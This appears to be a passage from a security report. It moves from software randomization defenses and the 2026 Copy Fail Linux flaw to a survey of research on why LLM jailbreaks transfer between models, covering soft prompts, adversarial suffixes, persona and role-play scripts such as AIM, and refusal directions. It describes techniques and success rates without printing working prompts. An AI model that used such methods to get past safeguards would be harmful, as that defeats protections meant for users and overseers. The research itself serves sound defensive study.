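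They tested this on a program of their own and on two existing ones. Version 2.0.5 of phpBB, software for running online forums, had a flaw that let attackers extract a user's password one byte at a time, and PHP-Nuke, a system for managing websites, had a flaw in its download page. The proxy blocked the attacks on both. It added less than a third of a millisecond to each query on average, and 6.5 milliseconds at most. But phpBB displays its SQL command whenever a search finds nothing, and this revealed the secret number. An attacker who has the number can write valid keywords, so the leak has the same effect as a leaked address under ASLR.

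The later *AutoRand* (Perkins, Eikenberry and colleagues, 2016) deals with this by removing the key from anything the program shows or sends elsewhere. It also rewrites compiled Java programs automatically, so developers don't have to change their code. The key is ten random letters or digits, which gives 62^10 possibilities, or about 60 bits. At 300 guesses a second, finding it would take over 40 million years on average.

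An evaluation team hired by the US government agency that funded AutoRand planted SQL injection flaws in eight large Java programs, creating 289 test cases. AutoRand blocked all 578 attacks and left the programs' behavior unchanged on all 1,444 harmless inputs. It slowed the programs by 4.9 percent on average. The team knew how AutoRand worked, but the result covers only injections that need SQL keywords, operators or comment markers. If a program doesn't check who owns an account, a customer can enter someone else's account number without using any of these.

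In Pucella and Schneider's terms, SQL injection is an interface attack on a program with ASLR and a resistable attack on one with randomized keywords. Keromytis, in *Randomized Instruction Sets and Runtime Environments*, explains that schemes like keyword randomization work by separating code from data. They add a rule the original program lacked, that only the programmer may write commands. A tool can enforce this rule without analyzing what the program does, because the programmer's commands are present when the tool runs and the user's text arrives later.

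Marking the origin of text in this way would not protect the shop. The server expects a number from the customer, receives one, and uses it as a number. The flaw is that the server accepts the customer's number at all, and only someone who knows how shops work would recognize that as a flaw.

### Attacks that change only data

A data-only attack corrupts memory without redirecting the processor. The attacker overwrites a value that the program uses to make decisions, such as a flag that records whether a user is an administrator. The program then runs its own instructions in a permitted order but reaches the wrong result. *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2005) showed that this was possible in real servers for file transfer, remote login and web pages. Most people in the field had thought such attacks were rare outside the laboratory.

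Chen and colleagues predicted that attackers would turn to these methods once defenders had blocked the usual ones. Twenty years later, the survey *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses* (Chong, 2025) reports growing research interest for that reason and finds that defenses are still inadequate. These attacks can do as much damage as taking over the processor's path through the program. They are also Turing-complete, meaning an attacker can in principle make the victim's own code carry out any computation.

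Instruction-set randomization doesn't stop data-only attacks, because the attacker injects no code. ASLR helps if the attacker has to give the full address of the value he wants to change, but not if he only needs to know how far that value is from the buffer. Suppose a program stores a 64-byte name immediately followed by a one-byte administrator flag in the same record. ASLR moves the record as a whole, so a name one byte too long overwrites the flag in every copy. Evans and colleagues note that standard ASLR doesn't change distances inside a record, and that a tool can't safely do so in general without a deeper analysis of the program.

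This attack uses undefined behavior, since the C standard doesn't define what happens when a program writes past the end of the name. It still succeeds with probability 1, because standard ASLR doesn't change what happens in this case. So attacks that use only defined behavior work on every copy, but some that use undefined behavior do too. Evans and colleagues describe similar attacks that overwrite only the lowest byte of an address already in memory. The rest of the address still contains the correct random offset, so the attacker can send the program to a nearby function without learning the offset.

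The table gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds against each defense used alone, assuming the attacker has no leaked information.

| Attack | ASLR with n bits | Instruction-set randomization | Randomized SQL keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overflow that jumps to a library function | 1/2^n | 1 | 1 |
| Overflow that runs the attacker's own code | 1/2^n | close to 0 | 1 |
| Overflow into a flag in the same record | 1 | 1 | 1 |
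| SQL injection that needs a keyword | 1 | 1 | 1/62^10 |
| False price sent to the shop | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Other schemes randomize the data itself. Evans and colleagues describe a system by Cadar and co-authors that XORs the contents of memory with secret random masks, so data written by overflowing one object becomes nonsense when the program reads it as part of another. A nonsense value may still be enough for the attacker. Suppose a program treats any nonzero value of a flag as "administrator" and scrambles the flag with one secret random byte. Whatever the attacker writes there, the unscrambled result is nonzero for 255 of the 256 possible masks, so the defense fails more than 99 percent of the time despite having eight bits of entropy. If the program accepted only one particular value, the attacker's chance would fall to 1 in 256.

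### Copy Fail

A Linux flaw called Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) was a large-scale example in 2026. It lets someone with an ordinary account on a machine become its administrator. An announcement quoted in a security mailing list message (James 2026, *CVE-2026-31431*) describes it as a logic flaw in the kernel's interface for cryptography. The exploit alters the kernel's in-memory copy of a file but leaves the file on disk unchanged.

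The makers of each version of Linux, called a distribution, choose a kernel version and compile it themselves, so kernel exploits often need adjusting for each one. Schneier (2026), in *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability*, calls the Copy Fail flaw the worst in Linux for years and reports that the same script worked unmodified on Ubuntu, Red Hat Enterprise Linux, Debian, SUSE, Amazon Linux, Fedora and most others. The script needed no distribution-specific offsets or lucky timing. CERT-EU's *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel ("Copy Fail")* (2026), a warning from the security service of the European Union's institutions, lists every mainstream distribution with a kernel built since 2017 as affected.

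The kernels differed in age and in how their makers compiled them, so this was a demanding test of natural variation. It wasn't a test of deliberate randomization, because the makers of these distributions weren't trying to confuse attackers. Kernel ASLR also offers no protection, because the exploit doesn't need an address.

Copy Fail counts as an interface attack under Pucella and Schneider's behavioral test, with respect to everything that varied between these distributions, because the same input had the same effect on all of them. This stretches the term slightly, since nobody intended the kernel to let ordinary users change files that belong to someone else, whereas the shop's programmer did intend the server to use the price it received. But an attack can also work on every copy because it exploits an error in source code that all the copies share.

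The shared source also meant that one correction was enough. According to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)*, the kernel's security team received the report on March 23, 2026, developers committed the fix on April 1 by undoing an optimization from 2017, and public disclosure followed on April 29. Each distribution still had to build and ship its own corrected kernel, and on April 30 CERT-EU found that none had done so, although a working exploit was already public. By May 6, SUSE had released updates, including patches that administrators can apply to a running kernel, according to a vendor statement published by CERT/CC (2026).

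### Comparing copies instead of hiding keys

N-variant systems need no secret key. Instead, a monitor compares the behavior of different copies, or variants, to detect disagreement. Cox, Evans and colleagues presented the design in *N-Variant Systems* (2006). They built one version that gives two variants separate address ranges and another that tags every instruction, with 10101010 in one variant and 01010101 in the other. A variant stops if it meets an instruction with the wrong tag. Injected code can carry only one of the tags, so it fails in at least one variant.

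Cox and colleagues set two conditions for such a system. The first, normal equivalence, requires the variants to stay in matching states as long as nothing goes wrong, after accounting for the deliberate differences between them. The second, detection, requires that any input that compromises one variant push another into an alarm state, such as a crash. If both conditions hold for a class of attacks, the monitor can catch every attack in that class.

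In practice, the monitor can't compare the variants after every instruction. The main prototype, a modified Linux kernel, compared them whenever they asked the operating system to do something, such as read a file or send data. It carried out each shared request once and gave both variants the same result. An earlier version ran the variants on separate machines, where a difference between the clocks could cause a false alarm. When the variants used separate address ranges, the web server on the newer system took 17.6 percent longer to answer requests under light load. Under heavy load it handled about half as much traffic, because the system was doing all the computing twice.

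The false price raises no alarm in this system. Both variants receive the order, calculate a total of $1 and request a $1 charge, so the monitor receives two identical requests and approves them. The detection condition fails because the order harms both variants in the same way and neither enters an alarm state. Normal equivalence guarantees this outcome, since it requires the variants to agree on everything except the property the designers varied. Pucella and Schneider's theorem about running every morph and requiring unanimous output leads to the same conclusion, because the morphs by definition agree on an interface attack.

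Cox and colleagues also list memory attacks that their variants miss. Separate address ranges don't stop attacks that use only relative distances, such as the one on the administrator flag, and tagged instructions don't stop attackers who reuse the program's own code. Adding variants can cover more classes of attack, but each addition detects only attacks that depend on the property it varies. Cox and colleagues explain that combining n two-way differences takes n + 1 variants, because each difference needs a pair of variants that differ only in that respect.

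To catch attacks on a program's logic, they suggest adding a variant that other people wrote. For example, two copies of the Apache web server on Linux could run beside Microsoft's IIS server on Windows. The Apache pair would always detect attacks that use absolute addresses, and a disagreement with IIS might expose an attack on the higher-level logic. This works only where a second implementation exists. Two web servers can also give different answers to harmless requests, so the monitor has to separate the differences that matter from those that don't. The shop's owner would have to pay another team to write a second server, and the monitor would catch the $1 order only if that server looked up the price.

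## Which jailbreaks carry over from one model to another?

A compiler can build a thousand copies of a program that behave identically but differ inside. Neural networks, including language models, can differ in the same way. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) used a pair of such networks to explain why only some attacks carry over from one model to another.

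A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and computes its output from that list. Large models repeat this over many layers. The task doesn't determine what each position in the list stands for, just as a program's purpose doesn't determine the memory addresses of its libraries. Those meanings are set more or less by accident during training.

An attacker can change a model's input, such as the words of a request or the pixels of a picture, or leave the input alone and change the model's internal representation, which is made of numbers. Changing the representation directly requires access to the running model.

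### Two networks that always agree

Suppose a network turns some input into the pair (2, 5). It multiplies these numbers by its weights, (3, 4), and adds the results to get an output of 2 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 26. A second network stores everything rotated by a quarter turn, so it turns the same input into (−5, 2), has the weights (−4, 3), and outputs 20 + 6 = 26. The two networks give the same output for every input because the rotation applies to both the weights and every representation.

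Suppose an attacker raises the output by changing the input until the first network represents it as (6, 7), which gives 18 + 28 = 46. The second network represents the same altered input as (−7, 6), which gives 28 + 18 = 46. The attack transfers perfectly, and so would any other change to the input.

An attack on the representation, by contrast, does not carry over between these networks. For a given size, the change that raises the output most points in the same direction as the weights, so the attacker adds (3, 4) to the first network's representation, (2, 5). This raises the output from 26 to 51. If he adds the same (3, 4) to the second network's representation, (−5, 2), he gets (−2, 6), and the output is 8 + 18 = 26, the same as before the attack.

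Gupta and colleagues work this out for any number of dimensions. Let φ(x) be the first network's representation of an input x, w its weights, and Q the rotation. The first network's output is w · φ(x), and the second network computes the same output in rotated coordinates. Adding a change δ to the representation shifts the first output by w · δ but the second by w · (Qδ). For the attacker's best δ, the share of the effect that transfers is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. A quarter turn gives 0, as in the example. A half turn gives −1, so the attack shifts the second output by the same amount in the opposite direction.

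If the rotation is random, the share of the effect that transfers is usually tiny, because two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. With H dimensions, its average size, ignoring the sign, is about √(2/(πH)), or about 1.2 percent for the 4,096 dimensions that mid-sized language models often have. Half the time the sign is negative, and the effect pushes the second network the wrong way. The chance that a tenth or more of the effect transfers is below 3 in a billion, according to a bound that Gupta and colleagues give. They describe the harm as shrinking exponentially with the number of dimensions, but that holds only for the chance of strong transfer. Halving the average takes four times as many dimensions.

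The rotation works like the random key in the model of Evans and colleagues. An attacker who knows the rotation can rotate his change to match and get the full effect, while one who doesn't know it gets almost no effect. An attack on the input is an interface attack in Pucella and Schneider's terms, because every rotated copy responds to it in the same way.

The derivation predicts perfect transfer because it assumes that both networks compute the same function. Models from different companies don't, since they give different answers to the same question. The derivation shows why a secret set of coordinates can't stop an attack on the input, but it doesn't predict how often a jailbreak written for one company's model will work on another's. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a rotation, and they ran experiments on three kinds of model.

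### Training again from a new random start

The researchers first trained ten image classifiers of the same design on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs. The classifiers differed only in their random training seed, and each labeled about 95 percent of pictures correctly. They then took 20 pictures from one class and searched for a single pattern of small changes that would make a classifier assign them to a different, chosen class.

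Patterns added to the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers not used in the search. Patterns added to an internal layer worked on the attacked classifiers but much less often on new ones. Making the pattern stronger helped only against the attacked classifier, and searching against up to seven classifiers at once didn't seem to improve transfer. Attacks on the first layer sometimes carried over a little, perhaps because the networks had not diverged much by that layer.

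Retraining a model from a new seed is the closest a developer can come to recompiling a program with a different key. In this test, retraining defeated attacks that relied on internal coordinates but did very little against attacks that altered pixels. The models were small classifiers with the same design and training pictures, so independently developed systems may well differ more.

Gupta and colleagues tested transfer between language models using soft prompts. A model normally converts each fragment of text into a list of numbers before processing it. A soft prompt is a set of such lists, 80 in this case, that a search produces directly, so it need not correspond to any text. The researchers optimized soft prompts on one model at a time to make it comply with harmful requests, then applied them to other models that use lists of the same length. The study covered eight models and used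 another language model to rate how much harmful help each answer gave, on a scale from 1 to 5.

The soft prompts overwhelmingly failed on models other than the one attacked. They were also unreliable on the attacked model, where results varied a lot between the five runs of each search, and Gupta and colleagues say this limits their conclusions. A soft prompt that barely works on the attacked model is a weak test of transfer.

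The soft prompts did carry over between closely related models. The researchers trained one small Llama 3 model further on three different datasets, saving copies along the way, until they had 13 versions. Many soft prompts that worked on one version worked just as well on the others. Adapting a public model for its own customers therefore gives a company little protection, even against attacks tied to the model's internal coordinates.

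Gupta and colleagues measured the similarity of the models' representations in two ways. Cosine similarity, which compares representations position by position, was above 0.9 for any two of the 13 versions and below 0.05 for independently developed models. CKA, which compares the overall arrangement of the representations and ignores rotation, was above 0.99 for the related versions, but it also reached 0.99 for some pairs of independent models. Those pairs seem to arrange the same information in a similar shape but in unrelated coordinates, much like the two networks in the derivation.

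### Pictures and text

A vision-language model accepts pictures as well as text. Many such models connect a ready-made image encoder to a ready-made language model through a projector, a small trained component that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. Attackers can look for jailbreaks in either the text or the picture.

Image jailbreaks hardly transfer between models. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open models. They could reliably find an image that jailbroke the model or group of models they were attacking, but it had little or no effect on any other model, even one that shared an image encoder or language model with the target.

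Text attacks gave a very different result. Gupta and colleagues used 16 vision-language models without images, optimizing each suffix against two models and testing it on the other 14. The success rate of a single suffix ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the target. Suffixes seemed to transfer better to models built on the same language model as the ones attacked, while the image component mattered little.

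To find out why the picture attacks did not transfer, the researchers bypassed the projector by optimizing changes to its output, the converted picture, against the language model alone. These attacks did transfer. The paper's revised version for ICLR 2026, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, explains that text enters every model as discrete fragments, whereas each model's projector maps a picture to its own part of the internal space. It calls this mismatch a natural defense against transfer.

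Gupta and colleagues count such pictures as attacks on the representation, which is slightly awkward because a picture is an input like any other, and anyone can upload the same file to two services. If the two models computed the same function of pictures, the file would jailbreak both. The models don't, because each projector learned its own way of passing pictures on, whereas the language models learned from largely the same text. So an attack through an input transfers only if the models have learned to respond to that kind of input in similar ways.

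That similarity may grow. Gupta and colleagues cite work arguing that models' internal representations become more alike as the models get larger, partly because developers train them all on something close to the whole internet. They suggest that if this continues, even attacks on internal representations might start to carry over between models.

### Twenty models and 33 strategies

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, asked how much similarity matters for ordinary text jailbreaks. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies, including role-play scripts, persuasion, ciphers and ready-made suffixes, to each of 313 forbidden requests from a standard test set, producing 10,329 prompts. They ran every prompt ten times on each of 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from half a billion to 70 billion weights.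 A judge model then scored the more than two million responses.

Ten responses per prompt are more than most jailbreak studies collect. For nearly one prompt in five, the judge gave at least one of the ten responses the lowest possible score and at least one the highest, so a study that samples one response can record either success or failure for the same prompt on the same model. In a talk about the paper, Angell (2026) said that even ten were far too few to detect rare failures.

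The researchers call a jailbreak strong on a model if the judge gives the model's responses a high average score. To measure transfer from a source model to a target model, they take the jailbreaks that are strong on the source and average their scores on the target. They repeat this with stricter and looser definitions of "strong".

Similarity between models was harder to measure, because the models have different numbers of dimensions and can't be compared position by position. Angell and colleagues gave each model the same large set of harmless prompts, recorded its internal representation of each one, and listed which other prompts the model placed closest to it. The more two models' lists overlap, as when both place a question about baking bread near one about making soup, the more similar the models are. Rotating all of a model's representations doesn't change the distances between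 them, so two networks like those in Gupta and colleagues' derivation would count as identical.

Jailbreaks tended to transfer better between more similar models. The correlation was weak overall but stronger among models with at least 14 billion weights, and no pair of very similar models had low transfer. Models from the same family were more similar to each other, as one would expect if their developers trained them on the same data or trained one on the output of another.

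A listener at the talk objected to measuring similarity on harmless prompts, because a model would represent them almost identically just before and just after refusal training, yet would refuse dangerous requests only after it. Angell agreed that one could construct such counterexamples, but said harmless prompts made for a harder test of the hypothesis, so a correlation found with them was stronger evidence. That is a fair defense of the correlation, but similarity on harmless prompts still can't be all that determines whether a jailbreak transfers, because two nearly identical models can have very different safeguards.

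### Making two models more alike

A correlation could also arise because models in the same family share both their representations and their safety training. Angell and colleagues therefore tried to change similarity directly through distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher). They chose three pairs of models from different families and trained each student for one pass on its teacher's answers to harmless questions, mixing in roughly one refusal of a harmful request for every ten harmless examples. Angell explained that without these refusals, the training destroys the student's safeguards.

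Similarity between student and teacher rose quickly at the start of training and then leveled off. It rose most, from 0.28 to 0.42, for a student with 14 billion weights and a teacher with 27 billion. After training, jailbreaks that were strong on the student transferred to the teacher more often. With the fixed set of 33 strategies, the improvement was small for the smallest pair and larger for the bigger ones. The effect was clearer when the researchers optimized new suffixes against the student. The gain was again marginal for the smallest pair, but the transfer rate rose by almost half for the middle pair and by more for the largest.

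This is better evidence than the correlation, because the researchers changed the student and saw transfer change with it. But distillation changes more than similarity. The student also learns how the teacher words its answers and how it handles different kinds of question, and either could make a jailbreak carry over. The researchers also tested only three pairs, each trained once with one set of settings. Angell said in the talk that he and his colleagues weren't sure what mechanism caused the result.

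Distillation could also pass on resistance. One of the 33 strategies, a well-known role-play script called AIM, casts the model as an amoral chatbot in a story. Before distillation, one student, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion weights, complied with it readily, with an average score of almost 0.9, while its teacher, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, resisted it. After distillation, the student also began to refuse. When a listener asked whether the training had simply patched this one jailbreak, Angell warned against drawing any "wild conclusions" from the result.

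The safety gained by running two different models depends partly on how each was trained. Models from different companies may derive from the same earlier model, or one may have been trained on the other's output, and in either case their failures are less independent than they appear. Homescu and colleagues could make their Firefox builds differ as much as they liked, whereas a developer who trains a model on a rival's answers makes the two models more alike.

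### Personas and ciphers

Angell and colleagues also found that persona-style jailbreaks transfer far more often than ciphers. In his talk, Angell used "persona-style" to cover role-play as well as methods in which another language model rewrites a request to appeal to the target's helpfulness, for example by citing an authority or an educational purpose. Most of the jailbreaks this report calls semantic belong to this group. The researchers present the comparison as a qualitative pattern, so it is weaker evidence than the distillation experiment.

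Their explanation is that natural-language attacks exploit representations that models share, while ciphers rely on quirks of individual models. This pattern fits the distinction between logic flaws and memory exploits quite well. All the models learned from human writing, so they all have some notion of a professor who needs material for a lecture. Far fewer may have learned to read a particular encoding fluently without also recognizing a harmful request written in it.

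But a cipher can also fail because the model misreads it. Angell gave the example of a request with all its vowels removed. The model partly misread it and replied with harmless advice about logging in to another computer. The attack failed because of that misreading, not because a safeguard stopped it. If a cipher works on one model and fails on another because the second can't decode it, that difference tends to shrink as models improve, so a developer shouldn't count on it as a defense.

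### Suffixes that people can't read

A jailbreak's readability may not predict whether it carries over to other models. Optimized suffixes are an obvious test because they are often unreadable.

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and co-authors introduced the best-known method for finding adversarial suffixes. They searched for suffixes on open models, then used them against commercial models whose weights they couldn't see. According to Gupta and colleagues, a suffix optimized on the open model Vicuna raised harmful compliance by around 24 percent on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), Meade, Patel and Reddy disputed how general such results were.

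Later work offers reasons why some jailbreaks transfer and others don't. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin et al., 2025) found that optimized sequences work because they overfit the source model's weights, so they carry over poorly, like an exploit that relies on a memorized address. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, a 2025 paper on a different attack, remarks that prompts optimized on open models have had only modest success against commercial ones, except where the open model was distilled from its target. Vicuna is one such model, since its developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. This may partly explain the early transfer to OpenAI's models, and Angell and colleagues later produced the same effect on purpose. But it can't be the whole explanation if suffixes also worked on models from Anthropic and Google.

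Some jailbreak strings that mean nothing to people work on models they weren't made for. Researchers had tried years earlier to explain similar transfer between image classifiers, and *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes three of their explanations. Tramèr and co-authors identified conditions on the data under which attacks transfer between simple models. Demontis and co-authors pointed to the complexity of the models and to how similarly they respond to small changes in the input. Ilyas and co-authors found that different classifiers tend to learn similar "non-robust features", patterns that help a classifier get the right answer but are easy to disturb. People may not notice these patterns, but they are real regularities in the data, so a second classifier trained on similar data is likely to learn them too. If something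 like this holds for text, an unreadable suffix can exploit a property that many models share.

The same work on suffixes found three quantities that correlate strongly with transfer between language models. All three concern the internal direction that models use when they refuse: how strongly the request alone activates that direction, how far the suffix pushes the model away from it, and how far the suffix shifts the model in unrelated directions. Similarity in meaning between requests was only weakly related to transfer. The researchers also used the three measurements to make attacks more successful, so the quantities seem to affect success rather than just correlate with it.

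An unreadable jailbreak suffix can transfer to other models, but the only way to know whether it does is to try it on them. In Gupta and colleagues' test, a suffix that looked like random characters worked every time on one model and never on another. Appearance is not a reliable guide with programs either, since the $1 order looked ordinary and worked on every copy of the shop.

Angell said that optimized suffixes no longer work well on most models, which refuse despite them. All these transfer rates are therefore less useful for predicting attacks on current systems, though still useful for understanding why attacks transfer.

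### Role-play and persuasion

If semantic jailbreaks exploit concepts that models share, a role-play prompt developed on one model should work on others without changes. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) tests this directly. The researchers used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies a set of candidates and keeps the best, to evolve persona descriptions that made a model less likely to refuse. They then gave the same descriptions to models the algorithm had never used.

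Adding a persona evolved on GPT-4o-mini to attacks cut refusals by 70 percent on GPT-4o and by 50 percent on Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion weights. The personas also reduced refusals on Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3. Combining them with persuasion made the attack success rate 10 to 30 percent higher across models than persuasion alone. The researchers take these results as a sign that personas exploit a basic weakness in how models refuse, not a peculiarity of one model.

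The Qwen result is the more informative of the two because Qwen comes from a different company, Alibaba. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini come from the same company, which may well have trained them on much of the same data, so transfer between them is close to transfer between two versions of a program. The effect on Qwen was smaller but still large. However, fewer refusals don't necessarily mean more harmful help. For example, the model that misread the request without vowels didn't refuse it. Angell and colleagues found that weaker judges often count such answers as successful jailbreaks, which makes transfer look more common than it is.

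AIM shows that a jailbreak written in plain English doesn't always transfer. It relies on fiction and role-play, and every model in the study by Angell and colleagues can follow a story. Yet Angell said that it worked extremely well on only "3 to 6 of the 20 models", among them Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion weights and the Gemma 2 models, and was not very strong on the rest. One likely reason is that AIM is famous. Developers who had seen it could train their models to refuse it, and some may have done so while others didn't.

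Separating techniques from particular prompts makes these results easier to reconcile. Stack overflow is a technique that works against many programs, but each exploit fits only its own target. Persuasion and role-play may likewise be techniques that work on most models, while a particular script works on only some. Angell described persona-style attacks as the most common and most successful kind, but said the overall success rate across his safety-trained models was "pretty low".

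The 33 strategies were also written in advance and not adjusted to any of the 20 models. An attacker who fails with one persona can try another, or have a language model rewrite the request until something works. Transfer rates for fixed prompts therefore understate how often the technique would succeed against a new model. They are a better guide to what happens when someone posts a working prompt online and thousands of people paste it into whatever chatbot they use, the situation most like a worm spreading through identical machines.

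## Are role-play, hypothetical and persuasion jailbreaks logic flaws in concepts that models share?

A jailbreak such as AIM can rely on a concept that many models share, like fiction, and still fail on most of them. Whether the weakness it exploits resembles the shop's pricing flaw depends partly on what happens inside a model when the jailbreak succeeds.

### Two ways for safety training to fail

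*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for jailbreaks that much of the later work starts from. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these goals conflict, so that refusing would mean ignoring an instruction or producing very improbable text. The second is mismatched generalization. A model learns its abilities from far more kinds of text than its safety training covers, so it may have abilities that nobody has trained it to use safely.

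Wei and colleagues tested the idea of competing objectives on GPT-4 with pairs of prompts that differed in one respect. One prompt told the model to begin its answer with enthusiastic agreement, which makes a refusal an unlikely continuation. It got on-topic answers to 7 of 32 harmful requests, compared with 2 when the prompt asked for a neutral greeting instead. Another prompt ruled out the phrases that models normally use to refuse. It succeeded on 8 requests, while a version with the rules reversed succeeded on none. These counts are small, so the evidence is thin, but both differences go in the predicted direction.

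One test of mismatched generalization used Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Requests in Base64 succeeded 34 percent of the time on GPT-4 but only 3 percent on the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly couldn't read them. The more capable model was easier to attack this way because its safety training had not caught up with its ability to read Base64.

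*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) both place requests with an educational excuse under competing objectives, because the excuse appeals to the model's training to be helpful. But safety training may have included few requests with that kind of excuse, which would make this mismatched generalization. Or the excuse may work as it would on a person, so that the model treats the request as harmless and its goals never conflict. Wei and colleagues couldn't decide between such explanations because they had no access to the internals of GPT-4 or Claude and, as they acknowledge, could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly.

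### One direction that works against many jailbreaks

Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for a direction that corresponds to a concept. They record the model's activations, the numbers that make up its internal representation, on prompts that have some property and on prompts that lack it, then subtract the second average from the first. If harmful requests averaged (4, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1), the direction would be (3, 0), though real models have thousands of dimensions instead of two. Researchers can then add the direction to the activations or subtract it while the model runs, and see how the output changes.

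Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, applied this method to jailbreaks. For each type, they gave a model the same harmful requests with and without the jailbreak, and averaged the difference in activations over 282 pairs to get a "jailbreak vector". They then took jailbreaks of many types that had already succeeded, so the success rate started at 100 percent. They reran these while subtracting a single type's vector from the model's activations.

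On four easily jailbroken models, subtracting the vector left between 0 and 14 percent of the jailbreaks working, depending on the model and the vector, compared with 57 to 71 percent for a random vector of the same length. Vectors from readable and unreadable text worked about equally well. One from unreadable suffixes stopped role-play scripts, and one from Evil Confidant, a role-play script, stopped all 260 test jailbreaks on Vicuna 13B. On MPT 7B, a model from another company, the Evil Confidant vector left 11 percent working. The vectors also pointed in similar directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66, although persona scripts, fictional settings and changes of style formed groups of their own. Results were similar on three Llama models with stronger safety training, but Ball and colleagues had only 37 to 50 successful jailbreaks to test on each.

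Ball and colleagues conclude that different kinds of jailbreak share an internal mechanism. But subtracting any of the jailbreak vectors may just make the model more likely to refuse, which would stop a jailbreak however it worked. Subtracting them also lowered accuracy on a broad knowledge test, by 16 percentage points for Qwen and by up to 5 for the Llama models. The reverse experiment is better evidence for a shared mechanism. Adding a jailbreak vector made models comply with harmful requests far more often than adding a random one, which suggests that the jailbreaks push the model in a common direction by the end, even if they start in different ways.

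The experiment also applied each vector only to the model it came from, so it supports a link between kinds of jailbreak within a model but doesn't show that one model's weakness exists in another.

### Registering harm and complying anyway

Jailbreaks may share the mechanism of hiding a request's harm, but the evidence is mixed. Ball and colleagues built a harmfulness direction by contrasting harmful questions with harmless rewrites, and found that successful jailbreaks weakened it on most models. But the jailbreaks that weakened it most, which buried the request among unrelated ones or asked for a poem, were not the most successful. Evil Confidant weakened it rather little on Qwen yet succeeded about 96 percent of the time.

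To measure how much the harmfulness direction mattered, Ball and colleagues removed it from each jailbreak vector and repeated the test. On the larger Vicuna model, 48 percent of jailbreaks survived subtracting the modified vectors, up from 2 percent with the originals. Survival rose from 0 to 58 percent on Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, but only from 5 to 7 percent on MPT. Hiding harm therefore seems to explain a large part of the effect on most models and almost none of it on MPT. They caution that a single contrast between harmful and harmless prompts may not capture everything a model represents about harm, so some of what remained could still be harmfulness.

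Ball and colleagues recount that Arditi and co-authors found a refusal direction in a model's activations and showed that removing it is enough to jailbreak the model. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked whether that direction represents harm or only the act of refusing. In three open models, two from the Llama family and one Qwen, they compared activations at the end of the user's request with activations at the end of the fixed formatting that a chat service places after it. At the end of the request, harmful requests grouped together whether or not the model refused them. After the formatting, requests grouped by whether the model refused them.

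They then separated harmfulness from refusal by asking the model whether a harmless request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction left it at "No", which was both the correct answer and the word a refusal would start with. So the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgment of harm, while the refusal direction affects how readily it declines. On Llama 2 the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation in five model families, though its size varies from layer to layer, and suggests that some jailbreaks exploit it by suppressing refusal whether or not the signal of harm is present.

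Zhao and colleagues found cases that fit this. Unreadable suffixes and scripted templates generally suppressed refusal, but on some prompts the model's activations were still closer to those for harmful requests. With persuasion, the activations sometimes moved closer to those for harmless requests. A detector that flags a request when its activations are closer to the harmful group caught 42, 65 and 75 percent of successful persuasion jailbreaks on the three models, so the rest had activations closer to the harmless group. It caught every scripted template on the two Llama models, but only 54 percent on Qwen.

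This is compatible with what Ball and colleagues found. They measured whether a jailbreak lowers the signal of harm compared with the plain request, whereas Zhao and colleagues asked which side of a boundary the prompt falls on. A template can lower the signal and still leave the prompt on the harmful side.

*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) is the broadest comparison of attacks, covering seven jailbreak methods and five models. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell harmful from safe prompts by their activations. On Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, the probes were about 99 percent accurate from the middle layers on. In the early layers, they classified most jailbreaks as safe. They classified DeepInception, which nests one fiction inside another, as safe at every layer, but by the last layers they classified prompts from PAIR, in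 which a second model rewrites the request, as harmful. These results don't fully match those of Zhao and colleagues, who found that scripts more often left the signal of harm in place and persuasion removed it, so the kind of jailbreak alone evidently doesn't determine how a model will represent it.

In the same Llama model, He and colleagues also identified the component that contributed most to refusal and the one that contributed most to agreement. DeepInception cut the refusal component's activity to 10 percent of its level on a plain harmful request and raised the agreement component to its full normal level. Unreadable suffixes raised agreement to 98 percent but left refusal at full strength. GPTFuzz, which varies scripted templates automatically, reduced refusal to 28 percent, but agreement reached only 7 percent. The paper's summary that all the methods suppress refusal and strengthen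 agreement leaves out these differences.

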